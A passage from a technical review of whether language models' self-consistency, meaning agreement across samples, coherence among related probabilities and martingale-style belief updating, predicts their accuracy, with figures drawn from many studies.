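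Reasoning made agreement a slightly worse guide to correctness. For the smaller model, the AUROC of sampling agreement fell from 0.952 to 0.918 on the main mathematics set, and from 0.869 to 0.805 on the other four sets combined. But reasoning also reduced the share of problems on which fewer than half the runs were right, from 37% to 14% across the ten comparisons.

Althoubi tested seven ways of giving confident answers more weight, using eight models and five datasets, and none of the 280 combinations significantly improved on a plain majority vote. The weighted vote nearly always picked the same answer as the majority vote. What a token probability indicates can also depend on whether the model's reasoning is on. When Althoubi combined six scores to predict whether an answer was correct, a higher probability for the final answer counted in its favour with the smaller Qwen3 model's reasoning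 off, but against it with reasoning on. A likely explanation is that the answer has already been settled during reasoning, before the model states it. With the larger model, a higher probability counted against the answer in both modes.

### Errors shared between models

Asking a second model helps only if it makes different mistakes. Tan and colleagues found that, of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, only 9.6% led Llama 3.1 70B to make the same error consistently. They therefore had a second model read the first one's answer, trained a classifier on the second model's internal activity, and combined the two classifiers' scores. This improved detection of both kinds of error, as the last row of their results shows. The gain was largest with a much bigger second model, so some of it comes from that model's greater knowledge and not just from its making different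 mistakes.

Other studies found far more overlap. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models failed a multiple-choice question, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Shared errors explain part of this shortfall, though a vote that includes weak models can score below the best model even when models don't share errors.

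These results are compatible with the 9.6%. That figure is based on all the questions on which the first model made a self-consistent error, including those the larger model got right, and it counts only cases where both models made the same mistake in free text. The 87% covers only models that had already answered wrongly, on multiple-choice questions with few wrong options.

Models' errors seem to overlap more as the models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. The rate was higher for accurate models, and for models from the same developer or with the same underlying design. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy, and warned that this trend makes language models less useful for checking each other.

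In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Some of this correlation would exist even if the models were perfect forecasters, because two that both gave an event its true probability of 70% would have identical errors whatever happened. The gap between the models and people is more informative than the 0.77 alone, although the human figure comes from other research with different questions.

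### Bias, variance and total error

Statisticians divide error into bias, which persists from run to run, and variance, which changes. Suppose software marks each run 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and a model gets a question right in a fraction p of its runs. Then

error = 1 − p

bias² = (1 − p)²

variance = p(1 − p)

A model's error is the sum of a part from bias and a part from variance. If a model asked for Australia's capital names Canberra in 70% of runs, its error is 0.30, with 0.09 from bias and 0.21 from variance. A model that always names Sydney has an error of 1, all of it from bias. Variance shows up as differences between repeated answers, but detecting bias requires comparing the answers with the truth.

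In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) study the share of total error that comes from variance. They call this share error-incoherence, though it is unrelated to whether probabilities obey the rules of probability. They use the version above for coding tests and a logarithmic one for multiple-choice questions.

The share doesn't show how large the total error is. Here are three invented models, each tested on 100 questions:

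| Results over many runs | Error | Bias² | Variance | Variance share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 questions always right, 50 always wrong | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0% |
| 90 always right, 10 right half the time | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 50% |
| All 100 right half the time | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |

The model with no variance makes ten times as many errors as the one in the second row. The models in the second and third rows have the same variance share, but one is nearly always right and the other does no better than a coin toss. For a single question marked this way, the share is p, so a higher share means the model is right more often.

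The share shows how much averaging repeated answers could help. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers to each GPQA question from o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance was inversely proportional to group size, while bias didn't change. An assistant that takes actions often can't use this method, because it can't undo a payment or a file deletion and try again.

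Hägele and colleagues also tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and Qwen3 models on tasks that included coding and safety questions. The variance share was higher where models reasoned for longer or took more steps. This can be consistent with Althoubi's finding that reasoning makes wrong answers more alike, because the two studies measured different things. Althoubi switched reasoning on and off and compared only the wrong answers, whereas Hägele and colleagues mostly kept it on and compared all the answers. For example, if four of eight runs are right and the other four all give Sydney, the wrong answers agree perfectly, but the variance across all eight is as high as it can be.

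Their data also show that the variance share can rise while total error stays about the same or falls. When they split the runs on each question into those with more and less reasoning than usual, the longer runs had a much higher variance share but about the same accuracy. Larger Qwen3 models improved most in accuracy on the hardest questions, but the variance share on those questions stayed level or rose because bias fell faster than variance.

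## Consistency across related questions and its link to accuracy

Asking a model related questions may expose a mistake that repeating the original question can't, because the model makes it every time. A model that always overrates one candidate's chance of winning may still give a sensible probability for the opponent, and then the two probabilities sum to more than 100%. No theorem determines how many mistakes accompany this kind of inconsistency, so researchers have to measure the relationship. Some have tested whether more coherent models are more accurate, and others have tested whether a single model's errors are larger where its answers conflict.

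### Ten checks on forecasts

Consistency checks are most useful in forecasting because they need no answer key, and a forecast about 2028 cannot be scored yet. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) wrote ten rules that link the probabilities of related events. They applied these rules to forecasts from eight models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview, asking each question separately. The questions came from forecasting platforms and news articles, and covered events that happened after the models' training data ended but before the study, so the team could also compute Brier scores.

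They measure a violation by the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the model, in a market that pays according to the logarithmic score. If a model gives a claim the probability p and its negation the probability q, the guaranteed profit is

profit = −2 ln( √(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q) )

This profit is zero when p and q sum to 1. It is 0.010 for 0.5 and 0.6, and 0.057 for 0.89 and 0.01, although both sums differ from 1 by 0.1. The measure is stricter near 0 and 1, where a small change in probability changes the odds a lot. Paleka and colleagues count a profit of 0.01 or more as a failed check. By this standard, o1-mini, then one of the best reasoning models, failed more than half of the negation checks.

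The table shows how the average profit correlates with the Brier score across forecasters. A positive number means that less coherent forecasters were also less accurate. The second column shows whether a forecaster who answers 50% to every question would pass.

| Rule | 50% passes | Platform questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | yes | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Two wordings of A get the same probability | yes | 0.57 | 0.13 |
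| If A implies B, P(A) ≤ P(B) | yes | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | yes | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| P(A and B) is within the limits that P(A) and P(B) allow | yes | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| P(A or B) is within the limits that P(A) and P(B) allow | yes | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| P(A) = P(A if B) × P(B) + P(A if not B) × P(not B) | yes | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B and not A) | no | 0.20 | 0.63 |
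| P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B) | no | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| P(A) × P(B if A) × P(C if A and B) = P(A and B and C) | no | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| All ten together | no | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The two rules that multiply conditional probabilities work best on both sets of questions. The negation rule, the most familiar coherence test, has a negative correlation on the news questions. The reason may be that a check is more informative when vague answers don't satisfy it. A forecaster who knows nothing can pass seven of the ten checks by answering 50% to everything (second column), and the three it would fail have the highest correlations on the news questions.

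These correlations come from a small number of forecasters, so each is imprecise, and the highest of 20 figures is likely to be partly luck. But a second measure of incoherence, which treats violations as statistical noise, also gives correlations of 0.69 to 0.87 for the two conditional rules, so the link for those rules is probably real. Paleka and colleagues left out forecasters with Brier scores worse than 0.25, the score for always answering 50%. They say that including these forecasters would have unfairly favoured the link they were testing.

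### Guaranteed profits on stock forecasts

In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) searched for the most profitable combination of bets against a whole set of forecasts, instead of testing one rule at a time. They showed 15 models the last 60 daily returns of an unnamed stock and asked about its next return, measured in units of its recent standard deviation. They divided the possible returns into four ranges, with boundaries at −1, 0 and 1. These ranges combine into 14 events that are neither certain nor impossible, and they asked about each event in a separate conversation.

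In one unusually incoherent case, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 to one between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to one between −1 and 1. The first two sum to 0.7833, so the third is 0.0334 too high to match them. If each probability is treated as the dollar price of a ticket that pays $1 when the return falls in that range, a trader can buy a third of a ticket on each of the two narrower ranges, for $0.2611 in total, and sell a third of a ticket on the full range for $0.2722. If the return falls between −1 and 1, the trader collects a third of a dollar and owes the same amount. If it falls outside, no ticket pays. The trader keeps $0.0111 in both cases.

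If each forecast can be changed by up to the same amount, the smallest amount that can make the forecasts coherent equals this profit per dollar of total stake. Here, it is enough to add 0.0111 to each part and subtract 0.0111 from the whole.

The average profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. The models' rankings on the two measures were very strongly correlated (0.91).

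The models' Brier scores fall in a narrow range partly because nobody can predict much about tomorrow's stock return. If returns followed a bell curve, a forecaster who gave every event its long-run frequency would score about 0.205, in the middle of that range. The models therefore probably differed mainly in how well they turned a distribution of returns into 14 separate probabilities, and the coherence measure tests nearly the same skill. Some of the link between coherence and accuracy is also arithmetic, because incoherence itself adds to squared error. By the reasoning behind the dominance theorem, incoherence accounts for at least 0.003 of Mistral Small's Brier score, and the models' scores span only 0.019.

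Memorization could also have contributed to the link between coherence and accuracy. Some of the models were trained on data from after the test dates, and a model that had memorized the outcomes would be both accurate and coherent. But the prompts didn't name the stocks, and no model had a Brier score low enough to suggest much recall.

A model's coherence also depends on the prompt. Andrews and Sarkar added irrelevant remarks to the questions for GPT-OSS-120B, such as "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way." Most of the remarks increased the guaranteed profit, in some cases about tenfold. The largest increases came from a remark expressing optimism and from one in which the user admitted knowing little about forecasting but guessed 70%. A ranking of models by coherence may therefore not hold when users write chattier prompts.

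Without such remarks, GPT-OSS-120B answered 95% of the questions the same way in all five runs. These forecasts would have seemed almost perfectly reliable if judged by sampling agreement, but they conflicted with one another. Coherence tests can therefore find errors that repeated sampling misses.

### What a link across models leaves open

More capable models may simply be better at both forecasting and probability, in which case a coherence test measures general ability only indirectly. Paleka and colleagues compared their checks with the multiple-choice test MMLU. The forecasters' error rates on college-level MMLU questions correlated with their Brier scores at 0.55 and 0.38 on the two question sets. The correlations for the ten checks together were slightly stronger with the profit measure, at 0.62 and 0.49, and clearly stronger with the second measure, at 0.85 and 0.66. Coherence therefore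 seems to add something to a general test, though how much depends on the measure used.

A high coherence score can also come from a system that does nothing useful. Feng (2026), in *JevBench*, tested 21 openly released models of the same kind as Jev, which return a probability for every option instead of text. A typical question is which of three teams should handle a customer's message. Feng wrote 50 coherence rules, and a model passes a test if its answers miss the rule by no more than 0.05. The models' overall scores ranged from 56.5 to 83.9 out of 100. A program that ignored the message and gave every option the same probability scored 89.4, higher than any of the models, although its accuracy of 39.8% was no better than chance. Even this program isn't perfectly coherent, because it gives each of three teams a probability of one third but answers 50% when asked whether the message belongs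 to a particular team.

Of the 21 models, 14 share a general design. Their coherence scores ranged from 64.2 to 83.9, but their accuracy ranged only from 82.4% to 89.2%. Even models with very different coherence scores therefore differed in accuracy by less than seven percentage points.

People's probability judgments are also incoherent, in partly predictable ways. Support theory, as Li and colleagues summarise it, predicts that people's probabilities for a claim and its negation sum to about 1, while their probabilities for three or more exclusive possibilities sum to more than 1. It also predicts that people rate an event as more likely when its parts are spelled out. Jev shows the first two patterns. Its probabilities for three labels, exactly one of which applied, summed to 1.14 on average and exceeded 1 on 159 of 160 items. The token probabilities of Qwen3.8-27B summed to 0.71. Neither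 system gave a higher probability to "either B or C" than to "not A". Support theory describes which rules people tend to break, but it doesn't address whether the people who break them least make the best forecasts.

### Gaps and errors within one model

A user who wants to know which answers to check needs an item-level link. The best evidence for one comes from Potash, whose seven models answered questions with known probabilities. In one example, three sources have reported on whether a textile plant will close. Each source is either careful or careless, and the prompt gives their past records. The correct probability that one of them, the *Vigoum Gazette*, is careful is 0.258. The plant closes with probability 0.114 if the paper is careful and 0.374 if it is careless. The law of total probability then gives

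P(plant closes) = 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307

The gap is the difference between a model's direct answer and the one calculated from its answers for the components. The table shows the five models with enough large gaps for a comparison. Gaps and errors are in log-odds, where 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points for probabilities near 50%.

| Model | Rank correlation of gap with error | Error of direct answer, gap up to 0.1 | Error of direct answer, gap above 0.5 | Calculated answer closer to truth, gap above 0.5 |
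|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.49 | 0.41 | 1.68 | 64% |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.57 | 0.24 | 1.15 | 50% |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.55 | 0.21 | 0.85 | 50% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.75 | 38% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.89 | 28% |

Direct answers with a large gap had two to five times the error of those with a small one. Potash points out that part of this link is mechanical, because the gap can't be larger than the errors of the two answers combined. If the two errors are independent, equally large on average and normally distributed, the size of the gap and the size of the direct answer's error have a correlation of about 0.46, close to what Potash found. So the models' two routes to an answer behave roughly like two separate attempts at the same number. This helps with error detection, since both routes could have made the same mistake and agreed on it, as repeated runs of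 one question often do.

Differences in difficulty also strengthen the correlation. Some of Potash's prompts gave every number needed for the calculation, while others used words such as "usually". The direct answer's average error across models was 0.09 with numbers and 0.69 with words, and most models also had larger gaps when the prompt used words. A user can tell which kind a prompt is by reading it, so some of the information in the gap is available without a coherence test. Showing that the test adds information would require comparing gaps and errors among questions of the same kind.

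Some of the failures were clear mistakes. In one Potash item, technicians had chosen between fast and slow charging for 300 batteries from two production lines, and each speed was used mostly for one line. The models had to estimate what fraction of the batteries would keep their capacity if all of them were charged slowly. DeepSeek V4-Pro answered 0.6735, which is the rate among the batteries that were charged slowly and ignores the difference between the lines. Its answers for the components were all correct and, when combined, gave the true answer, 0.605. GLM 5.3 made the same kind of mistake about fast charging. In both cases, the large gap between the direct answer and the one calculated from the components indicated a real error in the direct answer.

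Simpler tests would have missed nearly all of these problems. For every model, probabilities that should sum to 1 were off by a median of no more than 0.02. A model that passes a negation test may therefore still be incoherent in longer chains of reasoning.

### Persistent incoherence and rewording noise

A gap can appear just because a model's answers change with the wording of the question. To separate this from a lasting conflict, Potash asked some questions in three wordings, beginning "What is the probability that", "How likely is it that" and "Estimate the probability that". Suppose the direct answer differs from the calculated one by +0.5, −0.5 and 0 across the three. The gaps average to zero, so the model is unstable but not biased in either direction. If the gaps are +0.4, +0.5 and +0.6, the conflict persists across wordings.

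Even if a model has no lasting conflict, the average of three noisy gaps is rarely exactly zero. Potash therefore subtracts the noise that should remain in the average:

persistent incoherence² = average of (mean gap)² − noise² / 3

GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap and almost the same rewording noise, 0.53 and 0.50. But persistent incoherence was 0.11 for GLM, statistically indistinguishable from zero, and 0.28 for Gemini. Averaging answers across several wordings should therefore make GLM more coherent, while many of Gemini's conflicts would remain. These estimates come from only 83 cases and their margins of error overlap, so the two models may be more alike than they seem.

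A fixed correction wouldn't remove most of the persistent incoherence, because a model's direct answer was too high relative to its components on some questions and too low on others. When different wordings of a question led a model to reason for longer or shorter, the longer reasoning was no more coherent.

Li and colleagues made a similar comparison for Jev by sending every question twice. Differences between responses to identical requests would alone produce an average negation gap of 0.013, but the actual gap was 0.064, about five times as large.

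Their data also suggest that, for some models, gaps may add little to confidence scores as a way to find errors. Jev's average gap was 0.142 when its probability for a label was within 0.2 of 50%, but only 0.018 when the probability was at least 0.4 away. Its large gaps therefore mostly occur where the probability already shows that the model is unsure. For Qwen3.8-27B's token probabilities, the gap was about as large when the model was confident (0.272) as when it was not (0.296), so these gaps contain information that the confidence score lacks. Li and colleagues didn't test whether that information predicts errors. They did find that on questions about whether one sentence follows from another, Qwen's gaps were larger where human annotators disagreed more (a correlation of 0.45), but this link was weak or absent for Jev.

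For ordinary factual questions, *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) reports that a model's confidence estimates are more coherent when its answer is correct. The method has the model generate plausible wrong answers and state its confidence in each answer separately. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia and gives 90% to Canberra, 80% to Sydney and 30% to Melbourne. These sum to 200%, which suggests that the model will accept almost any city proposed. Dividing by the sum lowers its confidence in Canberra to 45%. The model has to rate each answer separately because, if it saw them all together, it could adjust the numbers to add up to 100%.

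### Which of two conflicting answers to believe

A conflict between two answers doesn't show which one is wrong. When the calculated and direct answers conflicted in Potash's results, the calculated answer was usually better for Gemini 3.8 Flash, while the direct answer was usually better for Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. For Grok and GLM, the split was even. Across all questions, including those with small gaps between the two answers, the calculated answer was closer to the truth less than half the time for every model.

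Joy (2026), in *Do System One Decisions Add Up?*, found a larger contrast between two typed-decision models, Jev and Laya, a small open model. Each sorted 1,000 requests to a digital assistant into 150 specific categories, which belong to ten broad ones. Joy asked each model for the specific category directly, and also separately for the broad category and for the specific category within each broad one. Multiplying the probability of a broad category by the probability of a specific category within it gives a second estimate for that specific category.

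Jev was right 91.0% of the time when asked directly, but its step-by-step estimate was right only 68.1% of the time. Laya's accuracy rose from 23.1% when asked directly to 44.4% with the step-by-step estimate. Two other datasets showed smaller effects in the same directions. On this dataset, a company that always trusted the step-by-step estimate when the two answers conflicted would nearly double Laya's accuracy but more than triple Jev's error rate.

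Jev's case also shows that a large gap can be a false alarm. Joy added up Jev's probabilities for the specific categories within each broad one and compared the totals with the probabilities Jev gave when asked about the broad categories. On average, 35% of the total probability was distributed differently, yet the direct answer was usually right. For example, when a user asked for help with paying an electricity bill, Jev gave a probability of 1.000 to the correct category, "pay bill". When asked for the broad category, however, it chose "utility" and gave no probability to "banking", which contains "pay bill" in the dataset. The conflict came from an ambiguous category name, so it would have been a mistake to distrust the direct answer because of it.

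Better accuracy also didn't always bring better calibration. On one of the other datasets, the step-by-step route raised Laya's accuracy by 9.2 percentage points but increased its expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.046 to 0.124.

### Making forecasts consistent

If incoherence caused inaccuracy, removing it should make forecasts more accurate. Paleka and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o mini. Their program asked the model related questions, found the coherent probabilities that a trader would use to bet against its answers, and reported those instead. This made the forecasts more consistent on the rules the program used, especially the negation rule. It didn't reliably make them more consistent on other rules or more accurate.

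Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, ran a larger and more recent test. GPT-5.1, with access to web search, forecast 1,587 questions from prediction markets and public data series. For each question, another model wrote related ones, including questions about the opposite event, a set of alternatives of which exactly one must happen, and a series of increasingly general events. GPT-5.1 forecast these too, and its answers often conflicted. Its probabilities for an event and its opposite should have added up to 1, but the sum was typically off by about 0.2.

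The researchers then tried several ways of revising the forecasts. One, projection, makes the smallest changes needed for a group of forecasts to follow the rules. In another, they gave GPT-5.1 the whole group and told it to make the forecasts consistent. For their own method, they trained a smaller model on past questions with known outcomes, rewarding it for accuracy, consistency and staying close to the original forecasts. This model takes as input the forecasts in a group and GPT-5.1's reasoning for each.

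| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in violations of sums |
|---|---|---|
| Projection | −2.8% | −100% |
| GPT-5.1 told to make the group consistent | +4.0% | −100% |
| Average of ten runs of the same question | −6.6% | −42% |
| Trained model | −9.3% | −86% |
| Trained model, no reward for consistency | −9.7% | −52% |
| Trained model, without the reasoning | −2.7% | −82% |
| Trained model, ten runs of one question instead of related questions | −8.9% | −58% |

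The two methods that removed every inconsistency did little to improve accuracy, and one reduced it. The trained model improved accuracy much more, but apparently not because of consistency, since it did just as well when trained without the reward for consistency. It did almost as well when it was given ten forecasts of the same question instead of forecasts of related ones. Taking away GPT-5.1's reasoning removed most of the gain, so the model apparently improved by using past outcomes to learn how to judge the reasoning behind a forecast. But its advantage over a plain average of ten runs was small enough to be due to chance.

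The dominance theorem guarantees that a suitable coherent correction lowers the total penalty, but individual forecasts can still get worse, which helps to explain the weak result for projection. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, a forecaster gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least one point and a 50% chance of winning by at least five, although the second probability cannot exceed the first. Projection changes both to 45%. If the true probabilities are 40% and 30%, the second forecast improves, but the first, which was exactly right, becomes wrong. The sum of the squared errors falls from 0.040 to 0.025, but someone who wanted only the first forecast is worse off. Yuan and colleagues computed their main Brier scores on the original questions alone.

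Consistency still matters when people act on several forecasts together, or when the wording of a question is arbitrary. GPT-5.1's Brier score was 0.152 on the original questions but 0.176 on their negations, so a user who happened to phrase a question negatively would have got a worse forecast on average. The difference almost disappeared after the trained model revised the forecasts.

Another way to get coherent probabilities is to ask all the questions at once. When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions about a stock into one prompt, GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence fell to about the level that rounding would produce. This suggests the model can follow the rules of probability when all the events are in the same prompt. It also makes a coherence score from a single prompt a poor warning sign of unreliability, since the model may have adjusted its numbers to fit one another without knowing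 any more about the stock.

Improving calibration doesn't necessarily restore coherence either. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, found that models gave lower confidence to logically easier questions 31% of the time. Common ways of reducing calibration error left these violations unchanged. Recalibration curves that always rise keep the scores in the same order, so the easier question still gets the lower score.

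### How firmly a belief fits among others

In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) measure how well one of a model's beliefs holds up alongside its others. In their example, a model assigns the same probability to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway", but also finds "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible. Its belief that Oslo is in Norway is therefore more fragile than its belief about Paris. To calculate a belief's stability, they take the other statements the model doesn't reject, assume each one is true in turn, and find the share that leave the belief's probability above a threshold. If the probability stays above the threshold for 80 out of 100 statements, the stability is 0.8.

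The researchers estimated these probabilities with probes on the activations of 12 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, using statements about cities, medicines and the meanings of words. They then paired beliefs that had similar probabilities but different stability, and had a simulated user challenge each one three times. In 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject, the less stable beliefs changed more on average. This difference was statistically clear in only 11 of them, and in one combination the more stable beliefs clearly changed more.

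This link holds at the item level, but it predicts how much a model's probability moves under pressure, not whether the model is right. Movement can be an improvement if the user's objection is sound. Dies and colleagues point out that a false belief that resists all evidence against it would count as highly stable.

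## Consistency of beliefs over time and its link to accuracy

Temporal coherence concerns how a model's probabilities change, whereas logically related questions test whether they fit together at one moment. The change may occur along a chain of reasoning, over the turns of a conversation, across successive answers to one question, or between two dates. If the direction of the change was predictable, the earlier probability, the later one, or both were probably inaccurate.

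### The martingale property

Suppose a model gives a claim 80% and is about to read a report that is right 80% of the time. By the model's own probabilities, the report will support the claim with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Bayes' rule would then raise its belief to 94%. A contrary report, with probability 0.32, would lower it to 50%. The average of the two is 0.68 × 0.94 + 0.32 × 0.50 = 0.80, exactly where the model started. The belief is certain to change, but the expected change is zero. The martingale property requires this at every starting point:

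E(later belief | present belief) = present belief

A single change can't violate this rule, since any belief may rise or fall for good reason. One has to look at many questions. *Martingale Score*, by He, Qiu and colleagues, does so by fitting a straight line to them:

later belief − prior belief = β₀ + β₁ × prior belief + error

β₁ = Cov(change, prior belief) / Var(prior belief)

The slope β₁ is the Martingale Score. If the martingale property holds, the average change is zero whatever the prior belief, so the covariance and therefore the slope are zero. Suppose instead that claims starting at 0.2 move on average to 0.15, and claims starting at 0.8 move on average to 0.85. The changes are −0.05 and +0.05, so the slope is 0.10 / 0.60, or about 0.17. A positive score means that reasoning tends to push beliefs further in the direction they already leaned, which He and colleagues call belief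 entrenchment.

### Entrenchment in chains of reasoning

The study covered six models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1. The tasks involved questions from forecasting sites, opinions from a Reddit forum whose users invite counterarguments, and whether a conference would accept a paper. Each model ran with an instruction to think critically, with an instruction to argue only for its existing view, and with neither. With step-by-step reasoning, 51 of the 54 combinations of model, subject and instruction had positive scores. Oddly, the three negative scores all came from paper review under the instruction to argue for the existing view.

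The average score for a single step of reasoning was 0.037 in forecasting, 0.086 in paper review and 0.103 on the Reddit opinions. If a slope of 0.037 persisted for ten steps, beliefs of 0.2 and 0.8 would end up at about 0.07 and 0.93. When two copies of a model debated a forecasting question instead, 12 of the 18 scores were negative, and none differed clearly from zero.

In forecasting, setups with Martingale Scores further from zero also had worse Brier scores. On the fitted line, a Martingale Score of zero corresponded to a Brier score slightly below 0.25, which is what answering 50% every time would earn, and a Martingale Score of 0.04 corresponded to a Brier score above 0.25. These forecasts are unimpressive, but the direction of the relationship makes sense, because if 80% was the right probability to begin with, ending at 93% adds 0.017 to the expected Brier score. He and colleagues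 acknowledge that they don't demonstrate a link for paper review, and suggest that acceptance decisions are too noisy to serve as the truth. For the Reddit opinions, there was no truth to compare with.

The link is a pattern across setups, so a user can't use it to decide which of one model's forecasts to distrust. The setups also differ in both model and instructions. One instruction told the model to ignore all counterarguments, which could well produce both entrenchment and bad forecasts. However, He and colleagues found that the link remained in regressions that adjusted for such factors.

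A more basic problem is that the models under test didn't state any probabilities. GPT-4o read each chain of reasoning and gave a probability after every step, with instructions to give its own assessment "as an independent third-party observer". Its first probability was its belief before reading any of the reasoning. A positive score may therefore show one-sided text gradually persuading a reader, which matters to people who read such text but isn't the same as the tested model becoming more confident. Other judge models and two people gave ratings that correlated with GPT-4o's at between 0.72 and 0.88. This shows that the ratings are reproducible, but it doesn't show that they measure the tested models' own beliefs, because all the judges did the same task.

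### Noise that looks like overreaction

Any measure of belief contains some random error, and this distorts the slope. Suppose a model's beliefs are 0.2 on half of the questions and 0.8 on the rest, and never change, but each measurement is off by a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. A belief that happens to read too high the first time will usually read lower the second time. The measured changes therefore run against the measured starting points. If V is the variance of the true beliefs and σ² that of the error, an agent with a true slope of zero gets

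measured slope = −σ² / (V + σ²)

which here is −0.01 / (0.09 + 0.01) = −0.1. In the earlier example with a true slope of 0.17, the same noise would bring the measured slope down to 0.05.

Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, derived this formula and a correction for it. (Claude Opus 4.8 noticed the problem while searching for bugs, though its own solution was incomplete.) The correction replaces the present belief with the one measured a step earlier:

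corrected slope = Cov(next change, previous belief) / Cov(present belief, previous belief)

The error in the previous measurement does not affect the next change, so the bias disappears as long as errors are independent from step to step. Akke and colleagues checked this on 300 simulated runs of a perfectly rational agent with noisy beliefs. The uncorrected slope was −0.035, which would have counted as irrational. The corrected slope was 0.002, indistinguishable from zero.

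Noise of this kind lowers scores, so it can't explain why He and colleagues' scores were positive, and it may have made them too small. The size of this effect is unclear because their judge filled in all the beliefs for a chain in one reply, and an error at one step may have carried over to the next.

With the correction in place, Akke and colleagues found that models changed their estimates too much in response to new data, which is the opposite of entrenchment. Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose batches of experiments, such as which solvent and temperature to try in a chemical reaction, and saw the results before choosing the next batch. GPT-5-mini used their reasoning to estimate the probability each model assigned to an option being part of the best combination. A negative slope indicates overreaction, and the slopes were negative at every step.

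A second test, by the economists Augenblick and Rabin, agreed. It follows from the martingale property that a rational belief moves, in squared distance, by as much on average as its uncertainty falls:

E[(b₁ − b₀)²] = b₀(1 − b₀) − E[b₁(1 − b₁)]

If someone starts at 50% and ends up certain, the squared changes in their belief should add up to 0.25 on average. For a belief that goes from 0.5 to 0.9, then to 0.2, then to 1, the total is 1.29. One such path proves nothing, but if most paths look like that, the person is overreacting to new information. The models' beliefs moved too much by this measure, and they moved about three times as much after the first batch of results as after later ones.

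The two studies' findings are compatible. The models in He and colleagues' study mostly reasoned from information they already had, whereas those in Akke and colleagues' study received new measurements. A model could well grow more confident in its initial belief when it reasons without new data, but abandon that belief too readily when data arrive.

### Honest updating from a bad start

The 80% average in the report example was calculated from the model's own probabilities. If those are wrong, the model can fail the test even when it updates perfectly. Suppose that only half of the claims it rates at 80% are true. The report then supports the claim half of the time, and the average belief afterwards is 0.5 × 0.94 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.72. If the model is equally overconfident in its 20% beliefs, those rise to 28% on average. The slope is −0.26, although the model followed Bayes' rule exactly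 and became more accurate.

An underconfident model gets a positive Martingale Score when reasoning improves its calibration. Suppose it initially assigns probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6 to two groups of claims that are true 20% and 80% of the time, respectively. If reasoning moves those probabilities to 0.2 and 0.8, the model is now perfectly calibrated, but its score is 2, which He et al. would call entrenchment.

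A model that never changes its mind, by contrast, scores zero however wrong it is.

A nonzero slope is still evidence of a fault. If the prior beliefs are calibrated, and the later ones are calibrated given everything known by then, the average change must be zero. The score therefore tests initial calibration and updating together, and doesn't show which of them failed. Akke and colleagues similarly point out that an agent can satisfy the martingale property and still choose bad experiments, or violate it and perform well.

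### Repeated answers to one question

A cleaner test gives the model no new evidence. If a model generates several answers in a row, with its earlier answers included in the input, those answers add no information about the world, so its probabilities shouldn't change on average.

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, illustrate this with a drug trial of 100 patients. A company has results for 50 and asks a language model to generate the other 50, one at a time. Averaged over many runs, the prediction for patient 100 should equal the prediction for patient 51, because the model made up the 49 results in between and they add no new information. If the averages differ, the model has changed its forecast based only on its own outputs, which Falck et al. call an introspective hallucination.

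Their actual tests were simpler. They gave models such as Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a series of random outcomes, for example 50 tosses of a biased coin, and let them continue it. Most models passed on continuations of 25 tosses, although GPT-4 failed for two of the three coins. Failures were more frequent on continuations of 100 tosses. Small errors add up, so a model with a 1% chance of going wrong at each toss has a 22% chance of doing so within 25 tosses and a 63% chance within 100. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed even on short continuations.

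*From Drift to Coherence* applied the test to ordinary multiple-choice questions. Two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters wrote a series of answers to the same question, and the researchers read the probability of each option directly from the model at every step. On average, the probabilities drifted for about the first five answers and then settled. Seeding, which means putting five independently sampled answers into the prompt beforehand, removed much of the drift. So did further training in which the model learned to give the probabilities it would otherwise have reached later.

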